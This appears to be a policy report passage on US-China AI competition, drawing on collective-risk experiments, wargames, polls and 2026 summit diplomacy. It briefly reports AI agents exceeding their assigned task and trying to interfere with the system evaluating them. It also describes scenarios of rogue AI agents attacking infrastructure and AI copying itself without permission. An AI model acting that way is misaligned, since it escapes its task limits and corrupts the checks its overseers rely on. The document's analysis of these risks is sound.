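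Some forgotten failures resemble what a grand bargain would attempt. From 1976 to 1985, governments negotiated a UN code of conduct on transferring technology to developing countries, but never adopted it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the idea of common heritage to the Moon's resources, but no country that has sent people into space on its own rockets has ratified it. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but reached that figure two years late.

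Even a successful design can fail in a new setting. Diplomats modelled the climate treaties of the 1990s partly on the ozone agreements. They started with a general convention, then added a protocol with binding limits for rich countries, and they included money for poorer ones. But fossil fuels were far more valuable than CFCs and much harder to replace. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada withdrew from it.

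High compliance can also mislead, because states tend to join treaties that require what they already meant to do, and their compliance may owe little to the treaty. Most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 191 parties would never have built a bomb. The informative cases are the few governments that wanted something different and changed course, such as South Korea under American pressure, or China and India after rich countries agreed to pay for their switch from CFCs. In both examples, the other side offered or threatened something specific and could deliver it within a few years.

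## Laboratory experiments, simulation games and opinion surveys

Experimenters can give strangers a small version of the problem countries faced in the ozone talks, with real money, and change one condition at a time. This is useful because nobody can rerun the actual talks without the Multilateral Fund to see whether India would still have joined.

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put players in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot. Everyone kept what they had left if the pot reached €120, and otherwise risked losing all of it. When that risk was 90%, five groups out of ten reached the target. At 50% only one did, and at 10% none did.

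When players had a 10% risk of losing their money, it made financial sense to let the group fail. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20, while players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36 each. At 50%, both choices left players with the same amount on average. At 90%, players who didn't pay could expect to keep only €4, yet half the groups still failed. People may fail to prevent a disaster together even when they know it is very likely.

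All the players knew the odds, but governments thinking about AI do not. If three members of a group had believed the risk was 90% and the other three 10%, the sceptics might have refused to pay. The worried players would then have had to cover the whole €120, which was all the money they had.

### Rich and poor players

*Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) used the same game with a 50% risk, but made some players richer than others in some groups. A computer chose everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three, which left the poor with €28 each and the rich with €40. In the equal groups, it took €6 from everyone. Some groups could also make non-binding pledges about how much each player planned to pay.

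| | Reached the target without pledges | Reached the target with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal groups** | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Unequal groups** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The unequal groups had a narrow bargaining range. They still needed €84, or €28 from each pair of one rich and one poor player. If the group failed, a rich player could expect to keep €20 and a poor player €14. A rich player therefore gained from any deal that cost less than €20, and a poor player from any that cost less than €14. If the rich paid between €14 and €20 each and the poor paid the rest, nobody was worse off than if the group failed. If the rich paid €20 each, everyone finished with €20 and the rich gained nothing from the deal.

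Tavoni and colleagues found that successful groups tended to end near that equal outcome, and that their rich players signalled early that they were willing to pay more. This suggests that the United States and China should make poorer countries a concrete offer at the start of talks. But the poor players in this game had leverage that most poorer countries lack. Each rich player could pay at most €4 a round, or €84 together over the seven remaining rounds, so the rich could reach the target alone only if they all paid the maximum every round and finished with €12 each.

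These samples are small. If inequality made no difference, a drop from five successes to two, or a larger one, would still happen by chance about one time in six. The evidence that talking helps is stronger. A later experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, found that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even if they came from different cultures. Messages helped cooperative players keep paying after a bad start, but didn't change the behaviour of committed free riders. Players could also see what the others had paid, while a hidden data centre would be much harder to detect.

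### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied a different kind of uncertainty. In groups of ten, each player could buy up to 20 chips for a common pot, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid 5 cents to every player. If the pot fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15.

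In some groups, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In others, they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Players in a third set of groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that players nearly always avoided disaster when they knew the threshold that would trigger it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was.

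The payoffs explain why. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and each player has agreed to buy 15 chips. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves 95 cents, since the chip would have returned 5 cents, but loses €15 because the group falls short. If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200, holding back one chip still saves 95 cents but raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, an average loss of 15 cents for that player. Every player then has a reason to cheat a little, even though the missing chip costs the group twice what it saves.

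The same arithmetic implies that cooperation should fail once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested groups on both sides of such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it, as they had predicted. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players contribute more when they know that a threshold exists, even if they are unsure where it is.

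AI looks much more like the game with an unknown threshold. The two leading states might agree that losing control of a superintelligence would be terrible without knowing which training run would cause it. Each could tell itself that one slightly larger model was unlikely to do so. Evidence about which capabilities are dangerous might therefore help more than further evidence about how bad the disaster would be.

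A treaty can set its own limit, as MIRI's draft does at 10²⁴ FLOP. But a state that slightly exceeds the limit won't automatically suffer for it, so the other parties have to impose a penalty. In the game with an unknown threshold, a fine of just over 80 cents for each missing chip would have removed the reason to cheat, but only if the other players could count the chips.

### An AI race with real players

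In the climate games, participants pay for safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead gave 338 online participants a reason to hurry. Each participant ran a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In each round, participants chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew in advance which round would be the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and if the two tied, each won 50.

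Unsafe choices added to a company's risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. The rules give these average payoffs for a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe |
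|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher risks, both players do far better if neither races. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who makes none, and it adds little risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in how careful participants were when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, though they had expected more care at 90%. The data also didn't support their expectation that people who dislike gambling would choose Unsafe less often. The rival's last move best predicted an Unsafe choice. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80–90% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

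The evidence for the idea behind the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker. Players who had just chosen Safe against a Safe rival were less likely to choose Unsafe if they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they describe the findings as exploratory.

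The rules also gave the trailing player little to lose, because only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback. That resembles the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the weaker state is more willing to gamble. The experiment left out the danger that one developer's accident could harm everybody in a real AI race. It also didn't let the players negotiate, inspect each other or share the prize, so it shows how a race can become self-reinforcing but not whether a bargain would stop it.

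Forty-four percent of the participants lived in South Africa, so this is one of the few experiments on AI races with many players from a poorer country. But every participant played a frontier company, and none played a country left behind in the race.

### Simulation games about AI

Some researchers use role-playing games to find out what people with more expertise would do. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that its developers have run since about 2020, four teams usually play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and leading AI companies. The developers reviewed 43 games and found that a race generally emerged between the companies, which stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop whoever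 was ahead from deploying a transformative AI system.

Players also reached international agreements in many games, but the agreements were often fragile. The developers concluded that good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. Their evidence comes from the facilitators' memories of the games, so it is more reliable for common patterns than for how often rivals cooperated. The facilitators also decide what happens when a team takes a risk, so if they punish racing, players will learn that racing is dangerous.

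The American research organisation RAND runs a larger series, called "Day After AGI". Girven, who works on it, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. In a typical session, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior American officials advising the president in a crisis.

**Two Moonshots.** *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions of a game in which players learn that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already built AGI and asks for government help. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players favoured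 a more aggressive response if they believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

The players had identical briefings but still disagreed about how much harm a disaster would do and how valuable winning would be, the same two variables that decide the outcome in models of a race. This suggests that a crisis wouldn't by itself produce agreement inside the American government.

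*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a game called Robot Insurgency, held in spring 2025. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and water systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. If players blamed China, they treated the attack as an act of war and wanted to move first against China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. They saw these responses as incompatible, so cooperation depended on finding out who or what was responsible.

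This is encouraging for narrow measures such as crisis hotlines and joint investigations. It offers much less evidence about a grand bargain, because the players were responding to a common enemy after people had died. The major powers would have to agree to stop racing before any such deaths, while the enemy was still hypothetical.

Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and similar organisations. RAND chose people with relevant experience or an interest in AI, who may take its dangers more seriously than most officials do. RAND also wrote the scenario to emphasise a loss of control and gave players a list of possible responses. Girven says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

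No one in these sessions played China, so players could recommend an understanding with Beijing without learning whether Beijing would accept one. The sessions therefore cannot measure how often rivals cooperate.

Newer exercises have the same gap. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions about an AI-designed virus, in which 119 participants again had to consider how the United States should respond. The AI Futures Project has run a game similar to Plan A, in which the American president is unusually worried about AI and leads an international agreement to pause. This is useful for looking for weaknesses in a pause, but Washington's support for one is written into the scenario. One player thought the Chinese side could have done better by pushing harder for a deal early.

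*AI National Security Scenarios*, from the think tank CIGI, describes an exercise for Canada, a country outside the two leading states. CIGI and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office brought together people from government, universities and business for a full day in spring 2025. But Canada is a rich American ally with a strong AI research community, and none of these games had a team for a poorer country. They therefore could not show whether such a country would accept its share, hold out for more or offer a site to a developer trying to escape the rules.

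### What the public thinks about slowing down

Polls in the United States and Britain have found large majorities for slowing the development of the most powerful AI.

| Pollster or sponsor | Who answered | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, for the campaign group ControlAI | 2,344 British adults | January 2025 | Whether to ban AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
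| Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 American adults | April–May 2025 | Whether to keep safety rules even if AI then develops more slowly, or to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults | September–October 2025 | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

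Two of the surveys' sponsors campaign for a ban, and the wording of the questions affects the results. The Future of Life Institute's 64% figure combines people who want superhuman AI once it is safe with people who never want it. Many AI companies could accept the first position, at least in public. Gallup asked people to choose between safety and speed without mentioning that a rival might go faster.

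When Gallup asked about other countries, about four in five Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than they do. Many people must therefore want both safety rules that slow AI down and an American lead. A mutual slowdown that preserved the lead could satisfy them, but Plan A might not, because it would let China catch up.

None of the questions in the table is about an agreement with China. People who want American companies to slow down may oppose a treaty that depends on Chinese promises, while some who want to beat China may accept one that binds both countries. A useful poll would describe the inspections, the risk of cheating and what each country would give up. Support would probably fall as respondents learned about the drawbacks, though it might rise again if they thought the alternative was an uncontrolled race.

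In the 2023 survey that Roussel and colleagues used to estimate the danger, AI researchers were also divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, although most wanted more work on reducing the risks. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Despite their greater optimism, the experts were almost as likely as the public to worry that the government would regulate AI too little (56% compared with 58%).

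All of these polls were conducted before the heads of several AI developers called for a slowdown in September 2026. Opinions about a technology that people have only recently heard of can change quickly, especially once politicians take sides.

### Opinion in poorer countries

In a 47-country survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. A deal that delayed new AI might therefore be less popular in poorer countries than in the countries that wrote it. But the emerging economies in the survey include China, and the respondents answered online. In a country where most people have no internet access, an online survey mainly reaches those best placed to benefit from AI.

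Pew's survey of 25 countries in spring 2025 included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, but no country in the World Bank's low-income group. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans said they had heard or read a lot about AI, against about half of Americans. Many answers from these countries are therefore first impressions, and they are weak evidence of whether people would accept limits on frontier AI in exchange for a share of its gains.

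Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. A bargain run by the United States and China would put the two least trusted of these three regulators in charge, which is a practical argument for giving other countries a vote.

None of the poll questions described here covers whether AI's gains should go partly to poorer countries. The closest evidence comes from research on climate policy. In *Majority Support for Global Redistributive and Climate Policies*, Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch (2025) asked people in rich countries about a worldwide limit on carbon emissions, with permit sales funding an equal basic income for every adult. They told respondents that the average person in their country would lose money. About three-quarters of Europeans and just over half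 of Americans still supported the policy.

Fabre and colleagues ran further experiments to check whether people were only trying to sound generous, and concluded that the support was sincere. If AI's gains arrive as new wealth, voters might find them easier to share than money they already have. But voters might feel less obliged to share AI profits than to pay for climate change, because rich countries caused most of the climate problem, while many people will see AI profits as something their own companies earned. Recent cuts in aid also suggest that even sincere public support may not lead governments to pay.

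## How Washington and Beijing have acted

The offers a government makes and refuses show what it would give up for a deal. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI repeatedly since 2024, but at first they wanted such different things that they could barely agree on what to discuss.

### Geneva and "chips for safety"

Fudan University traces the official US-China talks on AI to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023. The first session took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. According to Singer, the meeting made no meaningful progress.

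The obvious compromise is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in May 2026 that Washington should reject this trade, as it had in 2024, along with any grand bargain. Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan gave a fuller reason that July in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He argues that AI safety is a complicated problem that keeps changing, so progress depends on people who want to solve it, and a government that did the work only to get chips would do it half-heartedly.

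That is a good argument against paying for research effort, which outsiders can't easily judge, but a weaker one against paying for something inspectors can check, such as a limit on the size of training runs. South Korea gave up its plutonium plant under American pressure, and its motives made little difference to the result.

The United States might also lose more than it gains by trading chips for safety measures. In the earlier example, it has a 70% chance of winning a race that carries a 20% risk of disaster. If selling China more chips cut the American chance of winning to 60%, and disaster were no worse than defeat, the United States would gain from the sale only if Chinese safety measures brought the risk below about 7%. If disaster were as bad as victory is good, the risk would have to fall below 15%. A smaller sale that cut the American chance by only two percentage points would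 be worthwhile once the risk fell below about 18%, even if disaster were no worse than defeat. So an American government that worries mainly about losing will find a large trade of chips for safety unattractive, but it might consider a small one.

### The Beijing summit in May

President Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists achievements including an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion a year of American farm products, but not AI. A few days later, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

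China's main aim had changed little since Geneva. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concludes that Beijing hoped to prevent new American tariffs and export controls and to gain time. Each side still treated the other as a threat. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) notes that the White House had accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and that Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

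### The calls for a slowdown

The pressure to slow down came from inside the American companies. In their July letter, employees asked for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) explains that such tools would let companies prove they were keeping their promises, but that the science behind the tools is at an early stage.

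In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", and over the weekend of the 12th and 13th the leaders of several other AI companies also called for a slowdown. Leicht says researchers were finding that their models helped them build better models faster and faster, while safety measures kept failing. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) mentions an incident, previously cited by Amodei, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

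Amodei proposed action inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. According to Leicht, the early stages would require companies to agree on what a slower pace means, such as a limit on what models can do or a rule about how much computing power goes into developing new systems. They would also need a way to check one another, such as independent evaluators with access to internal models and records. The government would have to remove legal obstacles and turn the agreement into law so that no company could quietly drop out.

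China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Trump indicated he wasn't interested in it. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

Singer attributes the Chinese response partly to fierce opposition to anything that looks like an American attempt to contain China's economy. But Singer thinks Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This view has some basis, since Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's.

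### Xi's visit to Washington

The two governments held their first AI dialogue of 2026 shortly before Xi's state visit in late September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it took place within a round of trade talks. The setting matters because Sheehan had warned against using the dialogue to bargain over chips. Trade negotiators spend most of their time exchanging concessions, so they could easily treat safety as one more item to trade.

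At the summit, the two sides agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said both countries would call the technology "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses that name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about AI far more capable than people. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one still calls the technology "AI".

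Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what counted as an "incident" or what a warning would contain. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the US had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

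The White House quickly set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman who welcomed further talks with Washington but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for AI governance.

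CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. That would help even governments that intend to keep racing, because an accident would be less likely to start a war.

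### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. China's commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export.

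ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the rules already require exporters to register sales of the listed technologies in advance, until a final list comes into force.

Beijing could use such controls to uphold a grand bargain or to work against one. A government that promises to stop dangerous AI from spreading needs the legal power to block exports, and China is now building that power. But Beijing could also use the controls to withhold AI technology from the United States, as it has done with rare earths. The draft suggests that Beijing thinks some of its AI work is worth copying, since a state that expected to stay far behind would have less reason to guard its technology.

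### Amodei's plan and David Sacks's reply

In November Amodei turned the appeal into proposals for American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

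The wait shows why Washington worries about acting alone. If China carried on at full speed and each wait delayed American developers by its full length, two waits of 60 days would erase a lead of four months, and four would erase a lead of eight months. With waits of 90 days, the shorter lead would disappear during the second wait and the longer one during the third. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, since developers could do other research in the meantime and Chinese companies learn partly from American models. But if AI progress keeps accelerating, the same number of days would mean more lost progress each time.

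David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for example by making them so expensive to follow that smaller competitors can't keep up. Sacks's complaint about Anthropic resembles Beijing's complaint about the United States. In both cases, the leader proposes a rule for everyone, and the others suspect it is meant to keep them behind.

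That objection partly applies to Amodei's plan. Risk assessments and resident evaluators would be a heavier burden for a small company than for Anthropic. But the wait would mostly restrict developers that already have very strong models, so it would give their competitors time to catch up.

### New chip curbs and the Shenzhen summit

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads AI talks with China for the United States, said in a speech on 10 November that Washington wants the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that this would not commit either side to slowing AI development.

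Six days later, and three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power they couldn't buy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

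Trump said after meeting Xi on 19 November that they both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents this as a difference in their approach to governance. Xi can also support coordination more easily while Trump refuses to be bound by it.

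The most specific result was on military AI. Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its scope is unclear, because Bessent referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might violate the broader version but not the narrower one.

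This promise is easy to make because neither leader wants to lose control of his own armed forces. It would be harder to keep in a war if waiting for a person to approve each action meant losing to a faster opponent. Neither country could easily check whether the other's software requires such approval, and either could quickly remove the requirement.

Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Florida on 14–15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Trade is more urgent for them, because their tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

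| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| May | The leaders agree to an AI dialogue | Only to talk |
| September | The leaders agree to regular exchanges and an incident channel | To talk and set up the channel, with no public rule on what to report |
| October | China drafts export controls on AI | Exporters must register sales of listed technologies |
| 16 November | The United States tightens its chip controls | Companies face new limits on supplying chips and computing power to China |
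| 19 November | The leaders favour "minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | A political promise, with the guardrails undefined |
| November | Amodei proposes legislation | Nothing unless it becomes law |

The legally binding measures restrict what each country's companies may supply to others. No measure in the table limits how powerful either country's own AI may become.

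### What the United States would pay for

Washington is afraid of losing its lead. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems. Officials who think the lead keeps the country safe would see a slowdown as making it less safe, even if it reduced the risk of an accident.

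The United States has still been willing to let China buy some chips. Bessent said the most advanced one that China could buy under licence was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. Washington permits those sales without getting any safety commitment in return, so its objection to trading chips for safety commitments can't be that all advanced chips are too dangerous to sell. A safety deal would have to offer enough to persuade Washington to sell the more advanced chips it now withholds.

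So far Washington has made only small concessions over AI itself. It gives up almost nothing by having an incident channel, and little by sharing information about testing if officials choose carefully what to share. A government that puts the risk of disaster fairly low might be expected to make only small concessions, but so might one that sees a high risk and doesn't believe China would keep a bigger promise. It isn't possible to tell from Washington's conduct alone which explanation is right.

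### What China would pay for

China has good reason to distrust calls for a slowdown, because American companies called for restraint while their government was trying to widen the American lead in compute. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that Washington fears a slowdown would let China catch up, while Beijing fears it would leave China further behind.

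Both fears can be reasonable because they concern different agreements. Washington fears that China would catch up if only the United States slowed, while Beijing fears that China would stay behind if both slowed and the chip controls remained. A mutual slowdown that also eased the controls would address Beijing's fear but revive Washington's.

It is less clear how much China would concede for chips now. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because the country was trying to develop its own chips. If so, letting China buy more H200s would gain very little on safety in return. Bessent has an interest in presenting Chinese demand as weak, but after years of American controls, China could sensibly prefer chips that Washington can't cut off.

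Renting computing power abroad doesn't delay China's domestic chip industry in the way that buying foreign chips does, and it may give Chinese companies better hardware. The United States thought this route worth closing, which suggests that Chinese companies still want advanced compute. A lasting guarantee of access might therefore be worth more to Beijing than one large shipment. But the United States has found this kind of promise the hardest to make, since its export rules have changed repeatedly.

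### What companies stand to gain or lose

A slowdown that bound every company would remove the fear of being overtaken and could save each of them money on an expensive race. Wagman says it is fair to ask whether a call for restraint from the leading companies serves their competitive interests. Companies can be motivated by both safety and self-interest, and a rule can reduce danger even if it also protects the profits of the companies that asked for it.

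Leicht warns that if a single major developer refuses to join, the world would still face almost as much risk. That is true if the danger comes mainly from the leading developer, because the one that refused would soon take the lead, but less true if every developer adds its own chance of an accident.

American competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less. Some people think the president could use it to stop the companies from coordinating. A law that imposed the same wait on every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private deal.

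Nvidia and other chip sellers lose Chinese sales under export controls. They would gain if a bargain relaxed those controls, but they could lose far more if it also limited how many data centres their other customers built.

### How the new Congress changes the prospects

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that their win made strong AI legislation much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and approving a formal treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

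A law like the one Amodei proposes would make American restraint more believable to Beijing. China could read the law and see whether regulators enforced it, whereas it has little reason to rely on a chief executive's promise. Washington would risk slowing down without getting anything from China in return. Congress could reduce that risk with limits that tighten if China adopts similar ones and relax if it doesn't.

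The new Congress could also make a bargain harder by writing chip controls into law, because a president could then no longer offer to lift them. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts already expect the new chip curbs and changing politics in Washington to test the two countries' truce. Trump might respond by seeking agreements that don't need Congress, but his successor could easily drop them.

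### Safety work in parallel

Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, and proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and they would share some of what they learned. For example, they might compare ways of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or escape its operators' control.

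People can also learn how to build dangerous models from tests, so Sheehan would share only methods that improve safety much more than capability. One that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. But the two sides shouldn't reveal how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

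Each country could learn from the other. American researchers have more experience of testing frontier models, while Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system for registering and testing AI. China's rules began as a way to control information, and Sheehan doesn't want the United States to copy them. But they contain practical lessons for regulating a fast-changing industry without slowing it dramatically.

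Sheehan also expects talks to reduce the fear that drives the race. If American officials know nothing about Chinese safeguards, they will assume there are none. Chinese officials could lie, but detailed questions would often reveal whether they had thought seriously about a risk. In Tan's model, a state has an extra reason to hurry if it thinks it has an 80% chance of building a safe AGI and its rival has only a 70% chance. If talks convinced it that the rival's chance was 78%, that extra reason would shrink by four-fifths. Talks that revealed how close each side was to AGI could have the opposite effect, but Sheehan's exchanges would be about safety practices.

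Parallel work might also weaken the case for a grand bargain. In the earlier example, the risk of disaster was 20% with racing and 5% with a deal, which left 15.8% of the gains to divide. If shared testing cut the risk of racing to 12% and the risk under a deal stayed at 5%, only 7.4% would be left. Racing would be safer, so both countries would have less reason to make a deal. Sheehan accepts that parallel work might not be enough, and it does not address a danger that better tests can detect but nobody knows how to fix.

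### Shared warning signs

Wagman's proposal goes further because it would require both countries to slow down in some circumstances. Governments that will never agree on censorship or military AI could still agree on which developments would be catastrophic, such as AI that copies itself without permission or helps people make biological weapons. They would then choose signs that such a capability was getting close, which could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of compute.

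If those signs showed that a dangerous capability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit. This arrangement, like the conditional treaty among the earlier drafts, could also suit a government that thinks the danger is remote.

Most of the signs appear first inside companies. A foreign government may notice a new data centre, but it can't easily see how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI. Wagman would have evaluators inside the companies do part of the monitoring, but admits that they can't solve the problem between rival states. Wagman thinks imperfect verification is enough if the chance of being caught and the consequences deter cheating.

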